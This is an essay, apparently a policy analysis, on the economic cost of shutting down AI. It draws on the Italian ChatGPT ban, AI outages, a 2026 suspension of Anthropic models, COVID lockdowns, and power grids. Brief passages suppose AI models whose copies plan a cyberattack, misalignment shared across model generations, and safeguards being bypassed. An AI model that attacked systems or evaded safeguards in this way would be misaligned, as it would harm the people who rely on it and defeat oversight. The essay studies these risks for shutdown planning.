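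Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond Code* that four working days may be too short to see much. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, and programmers took up new programming languages less often. Bonabi and colleagues also found that beginners had gained the most from ChatGPT, which contradicts the earlier finding. Perhaps beginners benefit at first from doing without a flawed tool and suffer once they get stuck, but neither team tested this.

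Even the larger estimate implies that people could produce about 94% of their normal output without ChatGPT. But we can infer little from this about a switch-off in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old and rather unreliable when Italy blocked it. Programmers had learned their trade without it, and they could still use GitHub's own AI assistant or get round the block with a virtual private network.

Economists studied customer-support agents who received an AI tool that suggested replies as they chatted with customers. The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about a third among the least skilled. During outages, agents who had used the tool still performed better than they had before they received it, evidently because they had learned from it. This benefit was greater for agents who had used the tool for longer and followed its suggestions more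 closely.

If AI always worked like this, people would be more capable after a shutdown than they were before AI. But these agents still did the whole job themselves, and on average they followed only 38% of the suggestions. Workers who check every suggestion and type the reply get daily practice, while those who hand a task to an autonomous AI agent and look at the result get much less and may suffer a lasting loss of skill. We would learn far more about how much workers depend on AI today from outages at a firm where they delegate whole tasks to it.

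In a small study closer to present habits, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without AI chatbots for four consecutive working days and keep a diary. They managed, but worked more slowly and less well. They underestimated how long tasks would take, and one had to reschedule work or put in overtime. Some accepted lower standards in their writing, and others put tasks off until the AI came back or dropped them. Several said they understood their work better when they had to do the reasoning themselves, and a few found that colleagues gave better help than the AI.

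Postponing a task is sensible when an interruption lasts four days, but it makes the loss look small. It would not work in a shutdown with no end date or in an ambulance control room. The study also left out the work that may depend most on AI. One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had a related problem with an experiment in which software developers did some of their work without AI. It wants to try shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants comply. As people rely more on AI, researchers may find it harder to recruit the people whose dependence they want to measure.

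Unplanned outages avoid this problem, since nobody volunteers for them, but so far they have produced little evidence beyond complaints. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, users filed 314,996 reports of trouble with Anthropic's Claude on the fault-tracking site Downdetector in the first quarter of 2026, compared with almost none in early 2025. Reports about ChatGPT peaked at roughly 68,000 on a single day in December 2025. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of an earlier ChatGPT outage, in December 2024, and finds both emotional attachment to the tool and practical reliance on it. Complaints show that people noticed the loss, but finding out how much less they produced would require measuring their work during the outage, as the economists did for the support agents.

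### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing yet to a government-ordered AI shutdown happened in the US in June 2026. Anthropic launched two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

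Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality in real time. It announced the shutdown the same day and apologised to customers for the disruption in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune had reported the suspension by 12:25 the next morning (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), so the shutdown came at most about seven hours after the order.

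The models were off only briefly. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the remaining controls had been relaxed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The episode shows how fast a government can withdraw an AI model when its developer obeys, and how an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. A hospital that depended on such a model would have had a Friday evening to find a replacement. But the episode provides almost no evidence about whether hospitals depend on such models. Nobody can dismantle a manual process in three days, let alone forget a trade, and customers could go back to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available throughout, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8. Economists would have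 learned much more if the government had suspended every Claude model after two years of use.

### How widely people use AI

Anthropic protested that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Large numbers like this are common in the debate over dependence, but they mostly measure access. ICTbusiness cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. A 2024 Microsoft survey, which Oh and colleagues cite, found that three quarters of knowledge workers used AI at work. A weekly user could be someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a pharmacist who can no longer check a prescription without one.

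Figures on completed work are more useful. In February 2026 METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Anthropic's Claude Code at about 4%. That is a large share for a single product, but losing it would not stop software development. Much of the additional software may also matter little to anyone but its makers. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps. On that evidence, consumers would hardly have noticed if the extra apps had disappeared.

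None of these figures counts the firms that use AI, and such a count wouldn't show how far output would fall either. It would treat a water company that uses AI to draft press releases the same as one that uses it to run the pumps. For the table above, we would need AI's share of spending and, much more importantly, the share of its work that people could take back. Adoption figures don't include that second share. A regulator could find it for a particular service by having the operator switch the AI off for a day, under supervision, and measuring what the staff deliver.

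Companies are selling AI to the services where that number matters most. Next to its June statement, Anthropic advertised a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services. The IT company will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build Claude-based products for clients in fields including healthcare and the public sector.

### Partial shutdowns and fallback models

Keeping part of the AI running can greatly reduce the fall in output. In the worked example, at an elasticity of 0.1, output falls by 86% if people lose nine tenths of their AI, by 31% if they lose half and by less than 1% if they lose a tenth. A partial shutdown might spare certain users, slow the system down, or stop only one developer's models. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow such intermediate steps, according to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026), which advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

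Stopping one developer's models should reduce output by much less than that developer's share of the market suggests. Baqaee and Farhi note that inputs from different industries are usually hard to swap, while firms within one industry can usually replace one another. Losing one AI company is more like losing Walmart, because its customers can switch to competitors, than like losing electricity, which is closer to losing every AI company. This holds only if the other companies have enough chips to serve the extra customers. If they are already at capacity, shutting down the largest developer could have the same effect as shutting down a large part of the industry.

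With a fallback model, switching off an AI is a partial withdrawal rather than a full one. One proposal is for regulators to require developers to prepare such models in advance, much as hospitals must have backup generators. In a hypothetical case, a company relies on a strong model to watch for cyberattacks, and the developer learns that copies of the model are planning an attack of their own. The developer and the company respond with steps they have rehearsed. The developer immediately sends the company's requests to an older, weaker model, adjusts the instructions to suit it, and makes its own alarms more sensitive. The company puts human security experts on call until the stronger model is safe to use again.

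The developer would have to pay for the preparation, including chips that stand idle with the older model loaded. Preparation would be compulsory because developers left to themselves will probably do too little of it. They earn money from a model that stays on, but most of the harm from one that should have been switched off falls on other people. How quickly the replacement must take over depends on the service. A self-driving car can't wait more than a few seconds, while a student with an AI tutor can wait until next week. The proposal would require more of developers than the Kill Switch Act, which would not itself require them to have a fallback model.

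A fallback model is of little use if it has the same fault as the model it replaces. In the June suspension, for example, the government acted because of a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without such a technique, and that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some similar way. If that is true, and the government's worry was justified, customers who switched to an older or rival model would still have faced part of the problem. Successive models could also share misalignment if developers train them by similar methods on similar data. Returning to a much older model reduces that risk but lowers output further. If people discovered after five years that every model from that period might be misaligned, the newest model they could trust would be five years old.

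Suppose a fallback model can do half of the AI's work, but there is a one in five chance that it has the same fault and must also be switched off. At an elasticity of 0.1, output falls by 31% if the fallback works and by 86% if it does not, for an average fall of 42%. A finance ministry might reasonably budget for the average, but a water company cannot, because it will face one case or the other. If it has let its manual crew go because it was relying on the fallback model, it will have no one to open the valves when that model is off too.

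## What the COVID-19 lockdowns do and do not show

In the worked example, losing AI reduced output by from less than 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The other half of premise 2 concerns whether a society could bear a large fall, and the lockdowns of 2020 are the usual evidence that it could.

### How far output fell

Statisticians have revised the figures for 2020 several times. The table gives the latest ones.

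| Country | April to June 2020 | The year as a whole | Return to the earlier level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 22.1% below late 2019 | Down 10.0% | Late 2021 |
| US | About 9% below late 2019 | Down a little over 2% | Early 2021 |
| India | About 24% below a year earlier | Down 5.8% (April 2020 to March 2021) | Late 2020, until a second wave of infections |

According to *Blue Book 2026* (2026), the latest revision from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), UK output fell by 2.8% in the first quarter of 2020 and by a further 19.9% in the second. It rose by 16.9% in the third quarter as businesses reopened, but did not pass its late 2019 level until the last quarter of 2021. The ONS raised its estimate of the fall for the whole of 2020 from 9.3% to 11.0% in August 2022, as Cyprus Mail (2022) reported, and later revised it to 10.0%.

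Many people remember a much larger American fall because the first official estimate for April to June 2020 was a drop of 32.9%. That was an annual rate, which is how far output would have fallen if it had kept dropping at the same pace for a year. In the quarter itself, output fell by less than a tenth, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has since revised its estimate to a slightly smaller drop. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the 2026 revision starts with 2021, so it does not change the figures for 2020.

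India's lockdown was among the strictest in the world. In May 2021 officials estimated that GDP had fallen 7.3% in the 2020–21 financial year. They later reduced the estimate to 6.6%, as NDTV reported, and then to 5.8%. In April to June 2021 output was a fifth higher than in the first lockdown, according to official figures reproduced by The Samikhsya, but still about 9% lower than two years earlier. These numbers may change again because the statistics ministry is recalculating older GDP figures with new methods and expects to publish them by December 2026 (MoSPI, 2026).

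Some of the gap between countries comes from the way they count public services. In British statistics, output falls when schools close and hospitals postpone operations, even if teachers and surgeons are still on full pay. When ONS's *Minding the Gap* (2021) left public services out of the comparison, Germany's fall became two percentage points larger, while the UK's hardly changed.

The record therefore supports premise 2 for a fall in output of up to about a quarter that lasts a few months. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 0.1, losing half the AI reduced output by slightly more than that, 31%, and losing nine tenths reduced it by 86%. No country in the table had a fall close to 86%.

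### How governments chose what kept running

On 19 March 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, published a list of workers who should stay at work. CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020) said that certain industries had "a special responsibility in these times to continue operations". The list was only advice, but governors gave it legal force. Texas, for example, attached the second version to a statewide order. CISA also recognised that some essential workers might be unable to work for health reasons.

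CISA's *Identifying Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19* (2020) names the 16 sectors on the list. They include water, energy, food, healthcare and emergency services, but also banks, chemical plants, arms manufacturers and information technology. Few people would die within weeks if a bank closed, but a power company has to pay its suppliers, and a hospital needs chemicals to disinfect its wards. A government that protected only the functions that keep people alive might soon find that those functions lacked supplies or services they depend on.

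Britain instead listed what had to close, mainly non-essential shops, restaurants, hotels, and recreational and personal services. Factories and building sites could stay open if they kept workers apart, which many found hard. Both methods produced much the same pattern, with the deepest cuts in services people could do without for a while.

### Critical and non-critical inputs

Governments drew up these lists in a hurry and largely by judgement. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues tried to be more systematic. For *In and out of lockdown* (2021), they asked 30 industry analysts whether each of 55 industries could keep producing if the product of each other industry were unavailable for two months. A steelworks can't run without iron and energy, but it can manage for a good while without restaurants and management consultants, even though it pays for both in normal times.

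In *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), the first version of this work, the analysts rated most inputs (2,338) as non-critical and only 477 as critical, with some in between. Simpler economic models leave out this distinction. A model that requires every input in fixed proportion predicts that closing restaurants will halt steel production, while one that applies the same elasticity of substitution to everything allows a steelworks to replace its iron with restaurant meals.

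The model runs day by day. Each industry produces the smallest of three amounts: what its workers can make, what its stocks of critical inputs allow, and what its customers order. In the version behind the original forecast, the lockdown took away labour according to the formula

lost labour = (1 − R) × (1 − E)

Here R is the share of an industry's workers who can work from home, and E is the share with essential jobs. For example, if 40% of workers can work from home and half the jobs are essential, the industry loses 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of its labour. The damage then spreads to its customers, who run down their stocks of whatever it no longer makes, and to its suppliers, who lose orders and lay people off.

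On 21 May 2020 the team forecast that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in late 2019. The ONS first estimated the fall at 22.1%, and after several revisions its current estimate is the same. The median forecast from banks and other institutions in May was 16.6%, and the Bank of England expected 30%.

This was a very good forecast, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The predictions for individual industries were wrong by 14 percentage points on average, and the model did badly on car manufacturing and air travel. Pichler and colleagues also found that different assumptions could lead to a similar total, because a harsher lockdown in a flexible economy reduces output about as much as a milder one in a rigid economy. Their forecast assumed a harsher lockdown than Britain's, because it used the Italian government's list of essential industries and Britain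 closed fewer industries. The results do support the general idea that an economy can go without most of its inputs for two months, so long as it keeps the critical ones.

Asking analysts the same question about AI would be cheap and useful. If a pharmacy chain could operate for two months without AI, then AI is a non-critical input for that chain, however much it uses it. Where AI is critical, the model implies a more sudden stop than the lockdowns caused. A carmaker that loses its steel supplier can keep producing until its stock runs out, but nobody can stockpile AI services, so a firm for which AI is critical would stop producing on the first day.

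### What made the fall bearable

Governments replaced much of the income that people lost. Under Britain's furlough scheme, the state paid 80% of the wages of employees whose firms kept them on without work, up to £2,500 a month. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs over 18 months and cost about £70 billion. The US relied more on unemployment benefits, payments to households and forgivable loans to firms. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for pandemic relief in all. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty rate, which takes government aid into account, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020.

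Furlough pay could not have protected poor households during the lockdowns if the goods they needed most had disappeared. Farms, power stations and supermarkets kept working, so a family with money could still buy food and heat its home. Furlough pay shares out what an economy produces, so if a shutdown of AI cut the food supply by a third, the same payments would mostly drive up prices, and a government would have to ration food instead. But income support would help a great deal if the shutdown mainly affected office work.

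Furlough also kept workers attached to their employers. In the model by Pichler and colleagues, this lets firms rehire faster once restrictions end.

Many others kept producing by working remotely. Nearly half of British workers did at least some of their work from home in April 2020. Without remote work, the hypothetical industry in the example above would have lost 50% of its labour instead of 30%.

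Governments could not have enforced the lockdowns against the public's will, and at first they had little need to. A YouGov poll in late March 2020 found that 93% of Britons supported the lockdown, and many people had started staying at home before it began. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *International comparisons of the economic impact of the pandemic* (2021) cites International Monetary Fund estimates that voluntary distancing accounted for about half of the fall in economic activity.

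This willingness declined over time. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio studied 152 countries in *Lockdown Fatigue* (2021) and found that restrictions did significantly less to prevent deaths after four months of strict lockdown, partly because people complied less. China kept its restrictions for far longer than most countries, but street protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of the policy within weeks.

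The public might tolerate an AI shutdown for less than the four months in *Lockdown Fatigue*. In 2020 people could see hospitals filling up and feared for their own parents, and staying at home made them safer immediately. A misaligned AI system might do no visible harm until it was too late to stop it. If so, voters would experience the shutdown mainly as a loss of services, imposed to prevent a disaster that experts still disagreed about.

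### The harm

The lockdowns caused a lot of suffering, even though society did not collapse in the countries in the table. India's prime minister announced the national lockdown on the evening of 24 March 2020, less than four hours before it began. Millions of migrant workers who were far from home immediately lost their wages. The Stranded Workers Action Network, a volunteer group, spoke to more than 11,000 of them over the next three weeks. Half had less than a day's worth of food left, and 96% had received no rations from the government.

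India had enough food. The state's granaries held more than 70 million tonnes of grain, and the government soon promised about 800 million people an extra five kilograms each a month. But the migrants had no money, and their ration cards often worked only in their home districts. This is an awkward case for premise 2, because it shows that people can go hungry in a country with enough food when the usual way of distributing it stops working. Governments and companies are now handing AI the sort of administrative work that distribution depends on, such as payments, benefits and deliveries, so a shutdown could disrupt it even when food is plentiful.

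In England, the waiting list for planned hospital treatment grew from about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic to nearly 7.8 million in September 2023. Maringe and colleagues (2020) estimated that late diagnoses during the first lockdown would cause about 3,300 to 3,600 extra deaths from four kinds of cancer within five years. Such deaths are easy to overlook because they come long after output has recovered.

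Children also lost schooling. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had fallen behind by about 35% of a normal school year's learning, with larger losses among poorer children. This harm came from closing schools, which a shutdown of AI would not require. People also wouldn't have to keep a safe distance from colleagues, so a hospital without AI could call in every nurse willing to work.

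### Jones's benchmark

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the pandemic as a guide to what society might sacrifice for safety from AI. Americans, in effect, gave up nearly 4% of GDP to deal with a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. This loss is larger than the fall in the table partly because output would otherwise have grown. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk of catastrophe over the next decade, which suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

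Jones also makes the argument without the pandemic. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Jones's model allows for safety spending that removes only part of the risk. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending could eliminate half of it, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. All these figures exclude future generations.

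The comparison with COVID-19 is the weakest part of the argument, and Jones does not rely on it heavily. He acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount to spend. The 0.3% figure also doesn't measure how many deaths the lost output prevented, because it is close to the share of Americans who died of the disease even with distancing and closures. And Americans did not choose all of the lost output for the sake of safety, since some of it would have happened in any epidemic.

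Jones asks how much people should be willing to pay, whereas premise 2 concerns how much they could survive. The two questions are connected because each death a shutdown causes counts against it at the same $10 million. Suppose a shutdown would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but reduce US output by 20% for two years. The lower risk would be worth $100,000 per person and the lost output $34,000, so the shutdown would be worth it. If it also killed 0.5% of the population by interrupting water or medical care, those deaths would cost another $50,000 per person and offset most of the remaining benefit. If it killed more than about 0.66%, it would no longer be worth it. Jones's approach can therefore justify a very deep recession to reduce the risk from AI, but only if essential functions continue.

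### How switching off AI would differ

Essential functions kept going in 2020, which makes the lockdowns a poor test of the reply. The engineers at a power station went to work as usual, with the same control room and the same software. Some fell ill, but nobody had to run the plant in an unfamiliar way, so they never had to use their fallback capacity. A shutdown of advanced AI would leave the same engineers in place but remove some of their tools. The lockdowns therefore provide a good deal of evidence about premise 2 but almost none about premise 3, that people can keep essential functions above the minimum.

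The cuts in 2020 also fell mainly on things that could wait. In one of their scenarios, Pichler and colleagues counted only 5% of British hotel and restaurant work and 7% of recreational and personal services as essential. People can put off a holiday or a haircut for three months with little harm. A shutdown of AI would cut output wherever AI did most of the work, which could include ambulance control rooms as well as marketing departments. If part of the AI kept running, governments could still use a list like CISA's to choose who got the fallback models first, but it would need to be much shorter, because CISA's covers 16 whole sectors and that is too many to prioritize.

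Much of the activity that continued during the lockdowns relied on computers. Office workers met by video, and online shopping rose from about a fifth of British retail sales to about a third within a few months. If a shutdown stopped only advanced AI, people could still hold video calls and order groceries online, provided that those services did not depend on AI. If it stopped all data centres, most remote work would stop too, though people could at least go back to their offices, which they could not do in 2020.

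People also expected to go back to the same economy after the lockdowns. A restaurant owner on government support kept the kitchen, the staff and the recipes, and waited. That explains much of the rebound in the third quarter. After a shutdown of AI there might be nothing to wait for, since developers could take years to build a system that anyone trusted, or never manage it. A furlough scheme, which pays people to stay at home until their old jobs come back, would then be the wrong tool. A government would instead need to move people quickly into jobs that AI had been doing, and pay retired workers to return and teach them, while the fall in output was doing lasting economic damage of its own.

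### Grounded pilots

Airline pilots had to relearn skills because output fell during the lockdowns, although the reply treats relearning skills and surviving a fall in output as alternatives.

By April 2020 airlines had parked well over half of the world's passenger aircraft, and many pilots did not fly for months. Under US rules, an airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings within 90 days has to requalify before flying passengers again. The rule exists because skills decay without practice, and there were signs of this as flights resumed. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported an increase in unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or badly lined up. The rate rose from 13 or 14 per 1,000 flights to more than 35 in May 2020, though emptier skies and unusual routings may explain some of the increase.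 In reports to a confidential NASA database, American pilots blamed lack of practice for mistakes such as trying to take off with the parking brake on.

The pilots were experienced professionals who had been away from the job for a few months. Airlines had simulators, instructors, written procedures and working aircraft to retrain them. They also had time, because passengers came back slowly and people can survive without holiday flights. Retraining could still take a while, since airlines could not retrain everybody at once. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots who each need two days in a simulator, and five simulators that take two pilots at a time. It can retrain an average of five pilots a day, so retraining them all takes 200 days.

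The formula for relearning time leaves out this queue. It also assumes that people start practising as soon as the AI stops. That is realistic for a waterworks crew, who would be working the pumps from the first morning, but not for a surgeon whose hospital postpones most operations because it can't schedule them without AI. While those operations were on hold, the surgeon's skills would decay, including those that AI had never taken over.

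## Power and water without AI

Premise 3 holds that people can keep essential functions above the minimum. Electricity and water are the first services to test it on, because hospitals, food suppliers and telephone networks depend on them. Whether the premise holds for these services depends on what utilities let AI do. Staff can go back to their own judgement if AI only gives advice, but if it controls equipment, something else has to take over at once. Utilities also use a great deal of older automation, such as relays, timers and ordinary control software, which would keep running if advanced AI were shut down.

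### AI on the grid today

Engineers have used AI in energy systems for decades (Kroposki, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). Most of it still forecasts or advises. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for 90% of the state's electricity use, with about 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other looks for unusual prices in the electricity market. ERCOT would like AI to give its operators recommendations in real time, but considers large language models too unreliable for critical work without expert oversight.

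*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) found much the same across American utilities, which mainly use AI to detect faults and make forecasts, and are cautious about letting it run anything on its own. One exception is Entergy Louisiana, which uses AI and smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, and whose system can reroute power automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage. If Entergy switched it off, customers would presumably have such outages again, a nuisance they lived with until recently.

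Direct control by AI is likely to spread. The meter manufacturer Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that AI could regulate voltage close to people's homes. The US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. One obstacle is that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why, according to an expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*.

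Regulators are only starting to find out how much utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, including whether they use older machine learning or generative models. Current uses include inspections, outage management and customer service, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the regulators spoke of a "growing dependency". A list of uses is a good start, but it would not show how well a utility could manage without AI.

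### Why the grid needs automation

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. The generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the motion of the spinning machines, and they slow down. At first, the frequency falls by

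f × p / (2H) hertz per second

Here f is the normal frequency, p is the shortfall as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H is how many seconds the generators could supply their full output from their motion alone. If H is 4 seconds and a European grid suddenly loses 5% of its supply, the frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would take just over three seconds to reach 49 hertz, the level at which European grids start to cut off some customers automatically to keep power on for the rest.

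No operator can react that quickly, so the tasks that keep the balance are divided by how fast they must be done. AI has so far been used mostly for the slower ones.

| Task | Time available | What does it now | After a shutdown of advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the frequency from falling | Up to about 30 seconds | Spinning machines, governors, batteries, relays | No change |
| Bring it back to normal | Seconds to minutes | Ordinary control software | No change |
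| Decide which power stations run | Minutes to a day | Optimisation software fed with forecasts, some of them from AI | Works, with poorer forecasts |
| Find equipment that is about to fail | Days to years | Staff and AI | Slower, with more outages |

Operators can do some of this by hand. They can telephone power stations to ask for more or less output, open and close circuit breakers, and tell local utilities to cut customers off. But they need the automation in the first row to hold the grid steady while they do it.

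Stewart and colleagues cite a finding that machine-learning forecasts, combined with live sensor data, reduced grid imbalances by up to 30%. Losing that improvement would mean up to 43% more imbalances than with AI. Operators could handle them by keeping more power stations on standby, as they did before, and customers would pay for the fuel. The cost would be higher if planners had come to rely on AI for capacity. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of extra capacity in existing transmission lines, and operators that had promised this capacity to new customers could not simply return to the old limits.

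Switching off AI would also remove some of the demand for electricity, which would be risky for the grid if it happened suddenly. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand, and both frequency and voltage rose, though not dangerously. If a government ordered every AI data centre off at the same moment, operators would have to handle a much larger drop. They would prefer to reduce the load in steps over several hours, but that might be too slow if the AI was dangerous. Once the data centres were off, the grid would be easier to run because the power stations that had supplied them would be spare.

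Shutting down all data centres would be harder on utilities than switching off AI alone. Stewart and colleagues report that many smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud services, partly because regulators watch them less closely than large ones. A rural utility that runs its outage map or control software in a rented data centre could lose it in a shutdown aimed at other organisations' AI.

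### Ukraine in 2015

Ukrainian crews have shown what people can do even without the older automation. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped the operators' computers and overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely.

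The companies sent crews by road to switch the substations to manual control and close the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. This supports premise 3, because the crews had lost far more than they would lose in an AI shutdown.

But the crews' job was easier than it sounds, because the hackers had left the power stations, the national transmission grid and the breakers in working order. The crews had to restore a connection without balancing supply and demand, and they had to visit each substation only once to get the power back. Running a network by hand for months takes many more people. For example, a hypothetical distributor that needs somebody at each of its 300 substations around the clock would need 1,500 trained staff, since each post takes about five people to fill. In Ukraine, the control centres had still not fully recovered two months later, and workers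 still had to operate some of the breakers by hand.

Operators of more automated grids might find even the first six hours difficult. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many American control systems lacked the manual backup the Ukrainians had relied on. A utility that operates its substations remotely also has less reason to employ people who live nearby and know them. Similarly, Stewart and colleagues expect that if AI takes over operators' tasks, the operators may lose the skills they would need when it is unavailable. They suggest fallback and manual arrangements for AI used in the most consequential actions. In May 2025 CISA and three other US agencies told operators of industrial control systems to practise running them by hand.

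### Restarting a dead grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, which affected around 60 million people. The final report by the European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting in Spain. The last stage took about 90 seconds, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the reasons for its speed. In the minutes before that stage, grid operators had reduced exports to France and coupled power lines in southern Spain, which raised the voltage.

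The speed of the collapse shows a limit to manual fallback, because people cannot control voltage across a country within seconds, however skilled they are. Ordinary automation does this today. If utilities gave the job to AI and removed the older equipment, relearning skills would not help after AI was switched off, and power would then get the fourth result of the test, no human solution.

Restarting is slower work and leaves more room for people. Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have pumps, fans and controls to run, so operators cannot just turn a dead grid on again. A black start proceeds roughly as follows:

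1. Operators start a few stations that can run without outside power, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines.
2. They send this power along a chosen line to a larger station, so that it can start too.
3. They connect customers in small blocks. A block that is too large slows the generators and can shut the whole island down again.
4. When two islands have matching frequency, voltage and timing, operators join them, and repeat until they have rebuilt the grid.

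Eight such islands were running in Spain by 15:30, although some of the first attempts failed and several lines repeatedly tripped, according to Power Peak Digest. Operators could also draw on the neighbouring grids of France and Morocco, which were still working. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, less than sixteen hours after the collapse. By 07:00, 99.95% of demand had been restored, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

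Operators need telephones and working substations to restart a grid, and during a blackout these run on batteries and diesel. European rules require backup power for the essential ones to last at least 24 hours. Spain's restart took about 15 and a half hours. If it had taken twice as long, it would have exceeded the legal minimum, and crews might then have had to go from substation to substation, as Ukrainian crews did.

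Operators' ability to perform a black start depends little on AI. Hardly any of them ever do it for real, so they learn the skill through drills, and an AI that takes over their daily work need not erode it as long as the drills continue. However, the drills are not guaranteed. Digital Substation lists compulsory tests of black-start stations, every three years or after major changes, among the lessons of the final report.

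### Texas in 2021

The Iberian blackout was total but short, and it came in mild spring weather. Reports link it to at least eight deaths, some from candle fires and generator fumes. In Texas in February 2021, most of the grid kept working, but far more people died.

A severe cold spell had raised demand to 69 GW, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 GW. Then power stations and gas wells began to freeze. In the early hours of 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed for more than four minutes at a level so low that generators would have disconnected to protect themselves after nine. ERCOT's operators prevented a complete collapse by ordering local utilities to cut customers off. At worst, the cuts reached 20 GW, or 29% of the 69 GW peak. They continued for almost three days, and some hit gas facilities that had not registered as critical, which left the power stations with even less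 fuel.

Texas counted 246 deaths, about two thirds of them from cold. The MIRI essay's figure of about 700 matches an estimate of how many more Texans died than usual. Even using the state's count, the death rate was about 60 times that in Spain and Portugal, although the Iberian count is rougher and probably misses some deaths.

A country can have enough electricity in total while some streets fall below the minimum service. Texas could still supply around 70% of its peak demand. If every household had lost power for seven hours a day, most could have kept their homes tolerably warm. But utilities had to spare the lines that fed hospitals and other critical users, and those lines took so much of the remaining supply that many utilities could not rotate the cuts, so the same districts stayed dark. In a University of Houston survey, Texans who lost power went without it for an average of 42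 hours.

Texas also came close to needing a black start, and most of the units it kept for that purpose broke down or ran short of fuel at some point in the storm. Had the grid collapsed, the restart might have taken weeks. The closest precedent for a blackout that long is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the grid in 2017 and some people waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months in a population of about 3.3 million, though the storm did much other damage besides cutting the power.

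### The cost of three months of blackouts

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a long partial blackout. It uses a published scenario in which AI systems that manage energy cause longer and longer blackouts, until countries remove AI from their critical infrastructure. It assumes that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the US and the EU would go unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per missing megawatt-hour.

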